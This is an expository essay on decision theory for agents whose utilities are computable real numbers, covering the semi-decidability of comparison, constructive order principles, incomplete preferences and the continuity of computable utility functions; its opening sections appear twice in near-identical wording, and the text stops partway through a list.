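# Decision making when comparing outcome values is only semi-decidable

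## Utilities as computable real numbers, and why comparing them is only semi-decidable

Decision theory studies how an agent chooses, or ought to choose, among the actions open to it. In the standard theory, the agent assigns every possible outcome a number, its *utility*, which is higher for more desirable outcomes, and takes the action whose utility is highest on average. An agent that runs as a computer program may be unable to make this final comparison, though most presentations of the theory take it for granted. Utilities are in general real numbers, many of which have endless expansions, and at any moment a program has computed only a finite part of one. If two utilities differ, a program can find out which is larger by computing both more and more precisely, but if they are exactly equal, neither extra precision nor any other general method can establish that. Computer scientists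 call a question *semi-decidable* when, as here, a program can always confirm one answer but not always the other.

### Utility and expected utility

Uncertainty enters the theory through probabilities. The *expected utility* of an action a is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes o, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o)

Suppose an action leads to an outcome of utility 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise to an outcome of utility 2. Its expected utility is 0.3 · 10 + 0.7 · 2 = 4.4. An agent that maximizes expected utility chooses this action over a guaranteed outcome worth 4 and rejects it for a guaranteed outcome worth 5. If the alternative is worth exactly 4.4, the agent is indifferent and may choose either.

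Philosophers and economists disagree about whether an agent has to do this arithmetic. Mentalists, as Lopez-Wild calls them in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, take utilities to be real features of the agent, and allow that the agent may calculate with them. Behaviourists hold only that the agent acts *as if* it compared expected utilities. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage defended expected utility theory this way, as a hypothesis to judge by its predictions. I doubt that the behaviourist view removes the problem of comparison.

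## Utilities as computable real numbers, and why comparing them is only semi-decidable

Decision theory studies how an agent chooses, or ought to choose, among the actions open to it. In its standard form, the agent assigns each possible outcome a number, called its *utility*, which is higher for more desirable outcomes, and takes the action with the highest average utility. Most presentations of the theory assume that the agent can always compare these numbers, but an agent that runs as a computer program may be unable to. Utilities are in general real numbers, many of which have endless expansions, and at any moment a program has computed only a finite part of such an expansion. If two utilities differ, a program can find out which is larger by computing both more and more precisely, but if they are exactly equal, neither extra precision nor any other general method will always show it.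 Computer scientists call this kind of question, where a program can always confirm one answer but not the other, *semi-decidable*.

### Utility and expected utility

Uncertainty enters the theory through probabilities. The *expected utility* of an action a is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes o, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o)

Suppose an action leads to an outcome of utility 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise to an outcome of utility 2. Its expected utility is 0.3 · 10 + 0.7 · 2 = 4.4. An agent that follows the rule chooses this action over a guaranteed outcome of utility 4, but not over one of utility 5. If the guaranteed outcome has utility exactly 4.4, the agent is indifferent and the rule permits either choice.

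Mentalists, as Lopez-Wild calls them in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, take utilities to be real features of the agent, which may calculate with them. Behaviourists hold only that the agent acts *as if* it compared expected utilities. The economists Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage defended expected utility theory this way, as a hypothesis to judge by its predictions. On the behaviourist view the agent need not compare anything, but an economist who wants to predict the agent still has to compute the utilities, as Lopez-Wild points out. And if the agent is a program whose behaviour correctly sorts every pair of options into better, worse and equal, it is itself a method for comparing utilities, however it works internally.

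Comparing outcome values is decidable when every utility and probability is a fraction. To compare p/q with r/s, where q and s are positive, we compare the whole numbers p·s and r·q. *On the Computability of Finding Capacity-Achieving Codes* (Gkekas, Mitsiou and colleagues, 2025), a paper on communication over noisy channels, constructs in full the programs for arithmetic and order on fractions, and all of them always stop.

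But restricting utilities to fractions would exclude much ordinary practice. Economists routinely define utilities over intervals of the real line, and Lopez-Wild observes that a theory limited to gambles with finitely many outcomes and fractional probabilities cannot include the normal distribution. Even a logarithmic utility for money assigns two pounds a utility of log 2, which is not a fraction. It is easy to assume that utilities are fractions without noticing. A forum post, *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, finds this assumption in an algorithm for updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen in advance. One step of the algorithm returns the action with the highest utility found so far. According to the post, that step works for whole numbers and fractions but not for real numbers.

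### Computable real numbers

A real number x is *computable* if there is a program that, given any whole number n, outputs a fraction within 2^-n of x. For π, the program may answer 22/7 when n = 9, because 22/7 is off by about 0.0013, which is less than 2^-9. That answer is not close enough for n = 10, but 355/113 is close enough for every n up to 21. The program must answer each request in finite time, but it never has to output π exactly.

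The error bound is essential. In 1949 the logician Ernst Specker constructed a computable sequence of fractions that rises towards a limit which is not a computable number (Avigad and Brattka 2012, *Computability and analysis*). Although a program can print the terms indefinitely, none can calculate how close each term is to the limit. In *Real Hypercomputation and Continuity*, Ziegler lists several weaker ways of presenting a real number to a machine, including approximation from below only. Some idealised agents can approximate their utilities only in this way.

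Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, argued that π, e and the real algebraic numbers (the real roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients) are all computable. Most real numbers are not computable, because every computable number needs a program and, as Lopez-Wild notes in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, there are only countably many programs, far fewer than there are real numbers. This matters little here, because an agent that is a program could not work with uncomputable numbers anyway.

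Sums and products of computable numbers are computable. We can approximate x + y to within 2^-n by computing x and y each to within 2^-(n+1) and adding the results, since the two errors total at most 2^-n. Products work the same way, but the factors need extra precision that depends on their size. So if an action has finitely many possible outcomes, and their probabilities and utilities are computable, its expected utility is a computable real number.

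A yes-or-no question is *decidable* if one program answers it correctly for every input and always stops. It is *semi-decidable* if some program stops whenever the answer is yes but may run forever when the answer is no. "Does this program ever stop?" is semi-decidable because one can run the program and wait for it to stop. If a question and its opposite are both semi-decidable, the question is decidable, because one can alternate steps of the two confirming programs until one stops.

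### The comparison algorithm

Let a and b be the utilities of actions A and B. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

1. Compute a fraction a_n within 2^-n of a, and a fraction b_n within 2^-n of b.
2. If a_n and b_n differ by more than 2 · 2^-n, stop. The action with the larger fraction has the higher utility.
3. Otherwise go on to the next n.

The answer is right whenever the algorithm stops. Each fraction is off by at most 2^-n, so the two errors together can account for a difference of at most 2 · 2^-n between the fractions. If the fractions differ by more than that, then a and b also differ, and in the same direction.

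How long does it take? Let δ be the true gap |a − b|, and suppose it is greater than zero. In the worst case both errors shrink the visible gap, which is then still at least δ − 2 · 2^-n. The algorithm is sure to stop once this exceeds 2 · 2^-n, that is, once δ > 4 · 2^-n, or

n > log2(4/δ).

For a = 0.5 and b = 0.5 + 2^-20, a gap of just under one millionth, log2(4/δ) is 22, so the algorithm stops by n = 23. If the fractions are exact, it stops at n = 22, and if the errors push the fractions apart, it may stop much earlier. Even tiny gaps take few rounds to detect, since halving the gap adds only one round to the bound. A gap of 0.1 is detected by round 6 and a gap of 10^-100 by round 335. However, the bound limits only the number of rounds, and each round takes as long as the programs for a and b need to deliver their fractions, which may be very long.

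If both utilities are 0.5, the fractions a_n and b_n both lie within 2^-n of 0.5, so they never differ by more than 2 · 2^-n and the algorithm never stops. After round 23 it has established that any gap between the utilities is at most 4 · 2^-23, and after round 1,000 that it is at most 4 · 2^-1000, but no round rules out all smaller gaps.

According to Avigad and Brattka, Émile Borel remarked around 1912, more than twenty years before Turing's paper, that computing two unequal numbers precisely enough will reveal the difference, but that in general nobody knows beforehand how much precision is needed. The formal system in *Extracting efficient exact real number computation from proofs in constructive type theory* (2022) likewise has an axiom stating that "less than" is semi-decidable, but no axiom that sorts every pair of numbers into less, equal or greater. In *Computable Variants of AIXI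 which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, Katayama (2019) writes that the most serious limitation of exact real arithmetic is that comparing equal numbers never ends, and notes that in the agent's decision formula this affects only the choice of a best action, not the calculation of the best value.

### Why no program decides equality

The algorithm above uses only approximations of a and b. Another algorithm could read the programs that compute a and b and determine from their code that the two values are equal. This is easy for some pairs, but no algorithm can do it for every equal pair, because the *halting problem* is undecidable.

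The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. In 1936 Turing proved a result closely related to its undecidability, that no general process determines which machines go on printing digits for ever. The modern proof assumes that some program H solves the halting problem. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text. D then runs for ever if P stops, and stops if P does not. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, so H cannot exist.

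To carry this over to utilities, take any program M, with its input fixed, and define a number x:

- x = 2^-k if M halts at step k
- x = 0 if M never halts

This x is computable even if we don't know whether M halts. Given n, an algorithm can approximate x to within 2^-n by running M for n steps. If M has halted at some step k, the algorithm outputs 2^-k, which is exactly x. Otherwise, it outputs 0. This is exact if M never halts. If M halts at a later step k > n, then x = 2^-k, so the error is less than 2^-n.

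Suppose some program E could decide whether two computable real numbers are equal. Given M, one could mechanically write down the program for x and use E to compare x with 0. E would find them equal exactly when M never halts. It would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such E exists.

Gkekas and colleagues give nearly the same proof with a slightly different number. They also show that deciding whether a < b is impossible, like deciding equality, because 0 < x exactly when M halts, and that both problems remain undecidable when one of the two numbers is rational, such as 0.

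Unlike strict order, equality is not even semi-decidable. A program that could confirm every true equality would confirm x = 0 whenever M never halts, and running M confirms the cases where it does halt. Running both in parallel would again solve the halting problem.

A choice between two actions can contain a problem of this kind. Let M search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Let action A have utility 0.5 and action B utility 0.5 + x. The actions are equally good exactly if no such number exists, which is Goldbach's conjecture. A general test for equal utilities would settle every conjecture of this form.

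Whatever M does, x is a fraction, either 0 or 2^-k for some k. Comparing fractions is decidable, so the obstacle must be the form in which the agent has the number. The agent can finish the comparison if it has a numerator and a denominator, but may not be able to if it has only a program that outputs approximations.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every pair, but particular pairs, and even large families of them, may be manageable. If two computable numbers are guaranteed to differ, the comparison algorithm always finds the larger. The logician H. Gordon Rice made this point in the 1950s, alongside a proof that equality is undecidable. For the real algebraic numbers, *Algorithmic homeomorphism of 3-manifolds as a corollary of geometrization* (2015) describes an encoding that makes both order and equality decidable. A designer who could keep all utilities inside that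 family would avoid the problem, but would have to give up π, e and most logarithms.

In practice, calculator users often expect results that depend on recognising two numbers as equal, and a program that compares equal numbers by approximation alone would hang. *Towards an API for the Real Numbers* describes a number type, now used in a calculator, that uses classical number theory to settle equality in many common cases. The procedure is partial, as the halting argument shows any such procedure must be.

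### Program code and streams of approximations

An agent may have a utility's *code*, the text of a program that computes the number, or only a *stream* of fractions, the nth within 2^-n of the true value. The stream comes from an outside source, such as a measuring device or another program whose text is hidden. The halting proof applies to agents that have the code. For streams, there is a more direct argument that does not involve halting.

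Suppose a program reads two streams that both repeat 1/2 forever, and after N fractions from each it stops and reports that the values are equal. If the second value were instead 0.5 + 2^-(N+1), the first N fractions of its stream could be the same, because 1/2 is within 2^-N of that value. The program would then read the same fractions and give the same report, which would be false. So no program that reads streams can safely report a tie.

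A verdict of "unequal" is safe because it still holds if either value changes by a small enough amount. *The physical Church-Turing thesis and non deterministic computation over the real numbers* (2023) states the general rule that if a program can confirm a property of a real number from approximations, then all numbers close enough to it have the property too. Being positive meets this condition, but being equal to 0 does not, since every other number near 0 lacks the property.

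Having the code of a program that computes a real number, rather than just its stream of outputs, does not help a machine decide a property of that number. *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute* (Hoyrup and Rojas, 2014) explains that any finite part of a stream fits infinitely many other numbers, whereas a program fixes its number completely. Its main theorem shows that, in a wide range of settings, the only extra information a machine can exploit from the code is an upper limit on the length of the shortest program for the number. This is sometimes useful, because a machine can confirm some properties of computable functions from the code but not from a stream of values. For *deciding* a property of a function that gives a value for every input, however, older theorems show that the code brings no advantage, and the machine "cannot do better than just running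 p", where p is the program. A computable real number is such a function, with n as input and a fraction as output.

The two forms differ in what it would take to overcome the obstacle. An *oracle* is a hypothetical device that can determine whether any ordinary program halts. An agent with the code for both utilities could use one to check whether the comparison algorithm ever stops on them, and if it doesn't, the utilities are tied. An oracle wouldn't help an agent with only streams, because that agent lacks information about the numbers, which no amount of computing power can supply. Ziegler makes the corresponding point about functions of real numbers in general.

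### Why decimal digits are a poor representation

Turing's more familiar definition, from 1936, calls a number computable if a program can print its digits. This definition picks out the same numbers, but digits are awkward to calculate with. Suppose a program adds 0.333… to 0.666…, reading one digit of each at a time. As long as every pair of digits adds up to 9, the sum could still be just below 1 or just above it, so the program cannot print even the digit before the decimal point. If the pairs add up to 9 for ever, it never prints anything. An agent that stored its utilities as digits could therefore get stuck while adding up an expected utility, before it had compared anything.

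Turning approximations into digits runs into the same trouble. If the approximations begin 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, the first binary digit is 1 if the number is 1/2 or slightly more, and 0 if it is slightly less. Turing proved that no general method can do this conversion in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem. A Correction* (1937). His proof assigns each machine a number that equals 1/2 if the machine never prints the figure 0. If the machine does print a 0, the number is less than 1/2 by a small amount that depends on the step at which the 0 appears. Good approximations to this number are easy to compute. A general method for converting them into digits would reveal from the first digit whether the machine ever prints a 0, and no program can determine that for all machines.

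Turing fixed this by changing the representation so that neighbouring ranges of numbers overlap. In the correction, he credits the idea to the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. Signed binary digits also make the ranges overlap. Each digit may be −1, 0 or 1, so a later digit can compensate for one that was slightly too high, and a program can output each digit after finite work. Fractions with an error of at most 2^-n have the same advantage and are simpler to reason about.

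Neither repair makes equality decidable, and neither would representing numbers by their ordinary digits. The nth binary digit of the number x from the halting proof is 1 if M halts at step n and 0 otherwise, so a program can print the digits of x one after another. But deciding whether x equals 0 means deciding whether all of its digits are 0, which is still the halting problem.

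## Strict preference, indifference and comparisons that never settle

Economists usually start from an agent's preferences and derive utilities from them. An agent *strictly prefers* A to B if it ranks A higher, and is *indifferent* if it ranks the two exactly equal. The standard theory includes a *completeness axiom*, which states that for any two options, the agent strictly prefers one or is indifferent. If the options have real-valued utilities a and b, this means that a > b, a < b or a = b, but no program can determine, for every pair, which one holds. How much of the axiom remains if claiming that one of several things is true requires a way of finding out which?

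### Order in constructive mathematics

*Constructive mathematics* keeps to that requirement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics*, a constructive proof of "P or Q" consists of a proof of P or a proof of Q, and a proof that something exists includes an algorithm for computing it. Constructive mathematicians have no method that settles every statement, so they do not assume the *law of excluded middle*, the rule that for any statement P, either P or not P holds. Most of them do not claim that the rule is false.

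Driessen and van de Ven (2026), in *Linear Systems and Eigenvectors in Constructive Mathematics*, treat a real number as a sequence of nested intervals that have fractions as endpoints and lengths that shrink towards zero. Then x < y if at some stage the interval for x lies entirely below the interval for y. The claim x ≤ y means that y < x is impossible, and x = y means that the two intervals overlap at every stage.

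The claim that any two real numbers satisfy x < y, x = y or x > y is equivalent to the *limited principle of omniscience* (LPO), which states that every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s either contains a 1 or consists entirely of 0s. To derive LPO from the claim, we reuse the number from the halting proof, with the place of the first 1 instead of the halting step. Deciding whether that number is positive or zero then decides whether the sequence contains a 1. For the converse, we compare x and y stage by stage, writing 0 while their intervals overlap and 1 once they have separated. LPO determines whether a 1 ever appears, and if it does, that stage shows which number is larger. LPO is also equivalent to the claim that any real number is either positive or not positive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* points out that no algorithm can do what LPO describes,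 even for computable sequences, and that ordinary logic is enough to prove this. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

An agent choosing between two options only has to find one that is at least as good as the other, and it can ignore whether they are tied. But the claim that x ≤ y or y ≤ x for any two real numbers also can't be proved in constructive mathematics. Diener (2018), in *Constructive Reverse Mathematics*, lists it as equivalent to the *lesser limited principle of omniscience*, or LLPO: if a sequence contains at most one 1, then either all its even places or all its odd places contain 0.

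The Internet Encyclopedia gives an example based on the decimal digits of π. Search them for a run of a hundred 0s, and suppose the first such run is complete at digit N. Let x have size (2/3) · 2^-N, with a positive sign if N is even and a negative sign if N is odd. If there is no such run, x is 0. Like the number in the halting proof, x is computable whether or not the run exists. When the entry was written, nobody knew whether it does. The encyclopedia uses x to show that one cannot always sort a number into positive, zero or negative, but x is also a problem for the weaker claim, because to assert x ≥ 0, one would have to rule out a first run that is complete at an odd digit.

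No program can take the code for any computable number and always report, correctly, either that the number is at least 0 or that it is at most 0. Suppose a program L could. Define a number x by running L on the code for x itself, which a standard construction in computability theory allows. The approximations to x are all 0 until L stops. If L stops at step k, let x be 2^-k if it reports "at most 0" and −2^-k if it reports "at least 0". Either report is false, so L cannot exist.

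Suppose someone proves that two utilities cannot be equal, but the proof doesn't show how far apart they are. In ordinary mathematics, it follows that one is larger. Constructively, x > y requires a stage at which the intervals separate, and the proof has not supplied one. By *Markov's principle*, a sequence of 0s and 1s that cannot consist entirely of 0s contains a 1, so such a stage exists. For real numbers, the principle is equivalent to the step from "x ≤ y is impossible" to "x > y", as *Classical consequences of continuous choice principles from intuitionistic analysis* (2012) notes.

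The argument for Markov's principle is that one can search until the 1 appears. Constructivists disagree about whether this is good enough, since the search has no time limit and, as the Internet Encyclopedia remarks, might outlast the human race. I see little reason for a designer of agents to reject the principle, because the comparison algorithm does stop on unequal utilities. Diener shows that LPO is equivalent to Markov's principle combined with the claim that any two real numbers are either equal or not equal. So if an agent could find out whether two utilities were equal, it could use a search to find the larger of any unequal pair.

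### Cotransitivity

Constructive mathematics does have a usable substitute for these principles, called *cotransitivity*: if x < y, then any z is either greater than x or less than y. Driessen and van de Ven give a short proof that doubles as a program:

1. Find a stage at which the interval for x lies below the interval for y, and let q be the distance between them.
2. Compute z until its interval is shorter than q.
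3. This interval is too short to touch both of the others. If it lies above the interval for x, report z > x. Otherwise it lies below the interval for y, so report z < y.

With x = 0.4, y = 0.5 and z = 0.45, both reports are true, and the program may give either, depending on the approximations it receives. The program always stops because the two reports overlap, so it never has to locate an exact boundary.

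For two utilities a and b and a small ε > 0, applying cotransitivity to 0 < ε with z = |a − b| shows that the gap |a − b| is either greater than 0 or less than ε. For ε = 0.01, the agent can compute a fraction within 0.002 of each utility. If the two fractions differ by more than 0.004, it knows which option is better. Otherwise, the true gap is at most 0.008. Driessen and van de Ven note that this weaker kind of decision is often enough in proofs where a classical mathematician would ask whether a number is exactly 0.

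The program needs an actual distance q between x and y. Driessen and van de Ven show that a proof that x and y are not equal is not enough, because cotransitivity for "not equal" is equivalent to a weakened form of LLPO that constructive mathematics also lacks. Anyone who accepts Markov's principle can search for q.

Economists have long used cotransitivity as a standard axiom about strict preference, under the name *negative transitivity*: if an agent prefers q to p, then for any third option r, it prefers r to p or prefers q to r. With indifference defined as the absence of strict preference, completeness follows if one assumes excluded middle, but not otherwise.

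### Expected utility when knowledge is partial

This affects the foundations of expected utility theory, which deals with preferences over *lotteries*, or probability distributions over prizes. The classical expected utility theorem is a *representation theorem*, meaning it proves that preferences meeting certain axioms can be described as maximising a utility function. Besides the ordering axiom, it uses *independence* (mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not change their ranking) and *continuity* (if q ranks between p and r, some mixtures of p and r are better than q and others worse). Bridges (1982), in *Preference and utility*, pioneered the constructive study of preference, and Richter and Wong later used computable functions to study it. Prasad (2023), in *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint*, extends the constructive approach to lotteries.

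In Prasad's theory, lotteries vary over a space X, whose points can stand for stages of knowledge or for possible values of some quantity. A *variable lottery* assigns probabilities to the prizes at each point, and these probabilities change continuously from point to point. The agent learns only that the actual point lies in some region. The answer to "does the agent prefer q to p?" is therefore the largest *open* region on which the preference holds. A region is open if, for each point in it, it also contains every point close enough to that one. If approximations can confirm a property, the points that have the property must form an open region.

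Let f(x) = x and g(x) = 1. The truth value of f < g is the region x < 1, and the truth value of f > g is the region x > 1. The functions are equal only at x = 1, and a single point is not an open region of the line, so the truth value of f = g is the empty set. If measurement can only place x inside an interval, nobody can confirm that f = g. An agent with utilities x and 1 for two options, who knew only that x was between 0.9 and 1.1, could assert neither a preference nor indifference.

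Prasad describes such options as not comparable, but the agent can never assert that either, because anything it asserts about a region must stay true when it learns more and the region shrinks. If it learns that x < 0.95, it can rank the options, and a claim that they were not comparable would turn out false. The agent could assert that no further information will ever produce a preference, but that is how Prasad defines indifference. An agent is indifferent over a region if it has no strict preference on any open part of it. So Prasad's non-comparability is an *unresolved comparison*, one that has not yet shown either option to be better.

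The classical theorem fails in this setting because its proof relies on excluded middle to separate two cases. If the agent is indifferent among all lotteries, a constant utility function represents its preferences. If it strictly prefers some lottery to another, that pair provides a scale for measuring the rest. Prasad's counterexample is an agent that can assert neither indifference among all lotteries nor a strict preference between any two.

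The example has three stages of knowledge. At stage 0 a mathematical conjecture is unresolved, at stage 1 someone has proved it, and at stage 2 someone has refuted it. The agent prefers prize 1 if the conjecture is true and prize 2 if it is false. The only open region containing stage 0 is the whole space, so at stage 0 the agent can assert only what also holds at both later stages. It therefore has no strict preference over the whole space, and the axioms hold there trivially. Every continuous function defined at all three stages of this space is constant. Constant utilities cannot rank prize 1 higher at stage 1 and lower at stage 2, so no utility function represents these preferences.

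Another example shows that even when a utility function exists, it may not be unique in the usual way. Let x run from 0 to 2, and suppose that the agent prefers prize 2 when x < 1 and prize 1 when x > 1. One representation gives prize 1 a utility of x and prize 2 a utility of 1. Another gives prize 1 a utility of 0 and prize 2 a utility of (1 − x)² when x ≤ 1 and −(1 − x)² when x > 1. Classically, any two such representations differ only in their zero and their unit. But converting the second representation into the first requires multiplying by 1/|1 − x|, which grows without limit as x approaches 1.

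Prasad repairs the theorem with an additional axiom, *minimal comparability*. It requires every point to have an open region around it on which the agent either is indifferent among all lotteries or strictly prefers at least one lottery to another. A single strictly ranked pair is enough to set a utility scale, with the worse lottery r at 0 and the better lottery p at 1. For any fractions v < w, the agent prefers a mixture of p and r with chance w of p to one with chance v. Negative transitivity then implies that any lottery q between r and p is better than the v mixture or worse than the w mixture, at least after dividing the region into smaller ones. Taking v and w ever closer together determines a single number, the utility of q.

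With this axiom, the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher, and if the comparison between two lotteries is unresolved, so is the comparison between their expected utilities. The result is local, and joining the local utility functions into one for the whole space requires a slightly stronger axiom. Assuming excluded middle for the space also restores a version of the classical theorem, but it removes all unresolved comparisons.

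The repair only partly helps with the three-stage example. We could satisfy minimal comparability by adding two prizes that the agent ranks the same way at every stage. But Prasad shows that giving prizes 1 and 2 utilities at stage 0 would then violate negative transitivity, so the theory has to leave those two prizes out until someone settles the conjecture. The theory can handle utilities that cross as a quantity varies, but it assigns no utility in advance to a prize whose ranking depends on the answer to an open question.

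### The small-improvement argument

Some philosophers think that two options can lack a ranking for reasons unrelated to unfinished computation. In an example from *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, by Bales, Cohen and Handfield, a flood threatens your mother and an avalanche threatens your father, and you can save only one of them. You have no preference, but then you remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims and not to relatives of avalanche victims. Saving your father with counselling is better than saving him without it. If the original options were exactly equal, the counselling would break the tie, and you ought to save your father. Many people would find that conclusion absurd, so Bales and colleagues infer that the options were never equal.

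Bales and colleagues call A and B equal in value if neither is better than the other and every third option C is better than A exactly when it is better than B, and worse than A exactly when it is worse than B. The improved version of saving your father is better than the original but not better than saving your mother, so by this definition saving your father and saving your mother are not equal. Two options are *incomparable* if, however much the agent computes, neither is better and they are not equal.

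A single real-valued utility cannot produce incomparability. Diener proves constructively that a < b, a = b and a > b cannot all be false. An agent may never find out which holds, but it can't establish that none does. Representing incomparability requires several utility functions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, prove that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences over lotteries that satisfy the other standard axioms. One option is at least as good as another when every function in the set ranks it at least as high. Suppose one function assigns 0.7 to A and 0.4 to B, and a second assigns 0.4 to A and 0.7 to B. The functions rank A and B in opposite orders, so the two options are incomparable. A program can confirm this because the comparison under each function stops, but no general program can confirm a tie.

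Now improve A by an amount ε that the agent knows, and compare the improved A with B:

- If the agent strictly preferred A, it still does. If it strictly preferred B by a margin δ, the improvement reverses the preference when ε > δ and creates a tie when ε = δ.
- If it was indifferent, the improved A is better by exactly ε. With ε = 0.01, the comparison algorithm is sure to stop by round 9.
- If A and B were incomparable, a small improvement leaves them so. In the example with two utility functions, adding 0.01 to both of A's values makes them 0.71 and 0.41, and the functions still disagree.
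- If the comparison was unresolved, it now settles, given enough time, unless B was ahead by exactly ε.

An unresolved comparison describes how far the agent has got in comparing the options, not a third relation between them alongside strict preference and indifference. The options may be tied or differ slightly in value.

### What an observer can learn before a deadline

Suppose an observer asks an agent which of two options it prefers, waits for a fixed time and gets no answer. The agent may be indifferent, may consider the options incomparable, or may have a preference that it has not yet computed. If it must act anyway, it may pick either option in all three cases, so its choice doesn't help the observer much in telling these cases apart.

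Offering a small improvement may not help either. If the agent knows the difference between the utilities only to within 0.05 when time runs out, an extra 0.01 may not change its answer, even if the options are exactly tied. This is a problem for the small-improvement argument. Bales and colleagues also describe someone who has no preference between a picnic and bowling, and still has none when the tram fare to the picnic rises by ten cents. A defender of completeness can reply that this person has a preference, or is indifferent, but has not worked out the two values to the nearest ten cents. To rule this out, the argument needs a premise about what would happen if the person kept thinking. I find the reply more convincing for the picnic than for the parents, where more precise evaluation seems irrelevant.

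A more patient observer can offer two improvements to A, one of ε and one of 2ε. By cotransitivity, B's lead over A is either greater than ε or less than 2ε, so at least one of the improved versions of A gets a definite comparison with B. With ε = 0.01 and a single utility function, this happens by round 10. If neither comparison has settled by then, the agent is not comparing on a single scale. But each round may take very long, so no deadline in hours is sure to be enough. Even with two definite answers, the observer cannot distinguish a tie from a lead smaller than ε, and would have to keep trying smaller improvements indefinitely to do so.

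An agent that mistakes one condition for another can lose money. Bales and colleagues describe an agent that has no preference between A and B, or between A and B+, an improved version of B, and accepts any option that is not worse than the alternative. It may swap A for B, pay ten cents to upgrade to B+, swap B+ for A, and start again, losing ten cents each time. If A and B are tied, the agent can escape by computing for longer, because it will discover that B+ is better than A. If they are incomparable, computing for longer does not help, and the agent needs another safeguard, such as remembering its earlier choices or sticking to a plan.

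Doubts about completeness are much older than this work on computation. The economist Robert Aumann called it perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. He thought the axioms in general describe real people inaccurately, but completeness is hard to accept even as a standard for rational agents. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a theory that does not assume it. One of the paper's theorems was false as stated, and Aumann's correction (1964) restored it under stronger conditions, for example when finitely many linear functions define the preference order.

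Bales and colleagues also argue from computational limits. There are infinitely many possible outcomes, and a finite agent can't form coherent preferences over all of them, so rationality can't require it to. This seems right, but it supports unresolved comparisons better than incomparability, because an agent that hasn't worked out a preference may still have one to find.

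## Why a computable utility function must be continuous

So far, each utility has been a single number with its own program or stream. An agent that faces many outcomes needs a *utility function*, a rule that takes a description of any outcome and returns its utility. These descriptions often contain real numbers, such as a temperature or a sum of money, and the agent can read only finitely many approximations to them before it answers. Every computable utility function is therefore *continuous*, meaning roughly that nearly identical outcomes get nearly identical utilities. Some preferences that seem reasonable do not meet this condition.

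### The proof

A function f is continuous at x if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that f(y) is within ε of f(x) whenever y is within δ of x. The function is computable if some program, given n and a stream of approximations to any x, outputs a fraction within 2^-n of f(x).

Suppose f is computable. Fix x and ε, and choose n large enough that 2 · 2^-n is at most ε.

1. Give the program a stream for x that is twice as accurate as it needs to be, with the kth fraction within 2^-(k+1) of x.
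2. The program outputs a fraction q within 2^-n of f(x). It does this in finite time, so it has read at most the first N fractions, for some N.
3. Let y be any number within 2^-(N+1) of x. For k up to N, the kth fraction is within 2^-(k+1) + 2^-(N+1) of y, which is at most 2^-k. A stream for y can therefore begin with the same N fractions.
4. On that stream the program again outputs q, so q is also within 2^-n of f(y). Hence f(x) and f(y) differ by at most 2 · 2^-n, which is at most ε.

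So δ = 2^-(N+1) works. Borel stated the result around 1912. According to Avigad and Brattka, he added that computing a function to a given precision also requires knowing how much its values vary when the input varies.

The proof uses only the fact that the program has read a limited part of its input, so it also covers programs with an oracle. Rauzy (2023), in *A generalization of Markov's approach to the continuity problem*, notes the converse, that every continuous function on the real numbers is computable with some oracle. Without an oracle, some continuous functions are not computable, such as the constant function whose value is the limit of Specker's sequence.

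The theorem puts no limit on steepness. A computable utility function can rise from 0 to 1 while the outcome changes by 10^-100, as long as it does not jump.

### Utility functions that read program code

If the agent has the code for x, step 4 of the proof fails, because the programs for x and y differ even if their first N outputs agree, and the agent might respond to the difference. The conclusion still holds, but it is much harder to prove. The logicians Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield proved it in 1957 for functions of infinite sequences of whole numbers. According to *Computable analysis on the space of marked groups* (2021), Tseitin (also spelled Ceitin) independently proved a more general version in 1962. This version covers the computable real numbers. Suppose an algorithm turns every program for a computable number x into a program for f(x), and any two programs for the same x lead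 to the same value. Then f is continuous at every computable number, and an algorithm can find a suitable δ for any given x and ε.

The halting proof is enough to rule out some jumps. Let f(0) = 1 and f(x) = 0 for every other x. Computing f to within 1/4 would decide whether a number equals 0, which no program can do even with the number's code. The same construction rules out any other jump that a program can approach through a computable sequence of points, which is essentially what the mathematician A. A. Markov proved. The full theorem must also exclude jumps that come without such a sequence. On the computable numbers, a program can find the sequence by searching through the fractions near the jump.

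The theorem for code depends on more assumptions than the theorem for streams. Rauzy observes that a halting oracle makes the function f in this example computable from code. The theorem also requires the agent to output a number. Friedberg found a property of computable numbers that a program can confirm from code, even though the numbers with that property do not form an open set. An agent that only had to confirm that an outcome was acceptable could therefore separate outcomes in a way that no continuous utility function could.

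A function can be continuous at every computable number and still be very erratic. Avigad and Brattka describe a construction by Oliver Aberth, which places ever steeper peaks along a sequence that converges to an uncomputable number. Only finitely many peaks lie near any given computable number, so the function is continuous there. But the peaks get steeper toward the uncomputable limit, so for a small ε no single δ works at every computable number. A function that a program can compute from streams for all real numbers in a closed interval cannot behave like this, because for each ε one δ works across the whole interval.

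### Three meanings of continuity

Decision theorists use the word "continuity" for several different conditions. Uyanik and Khan (2021), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, find no standard continuity assumption in economics. Three conditions matter here:

- **Continuity of utility.** Outcomes that are close together have utilities that are close together. This is the condition that computability implies.
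- **Continuity of preference.** For any option P, the options strictly better than P form an open region, and so do the options strictly worse than P. If the agent prefers Q to P, it also prefers everything close enough to Q.
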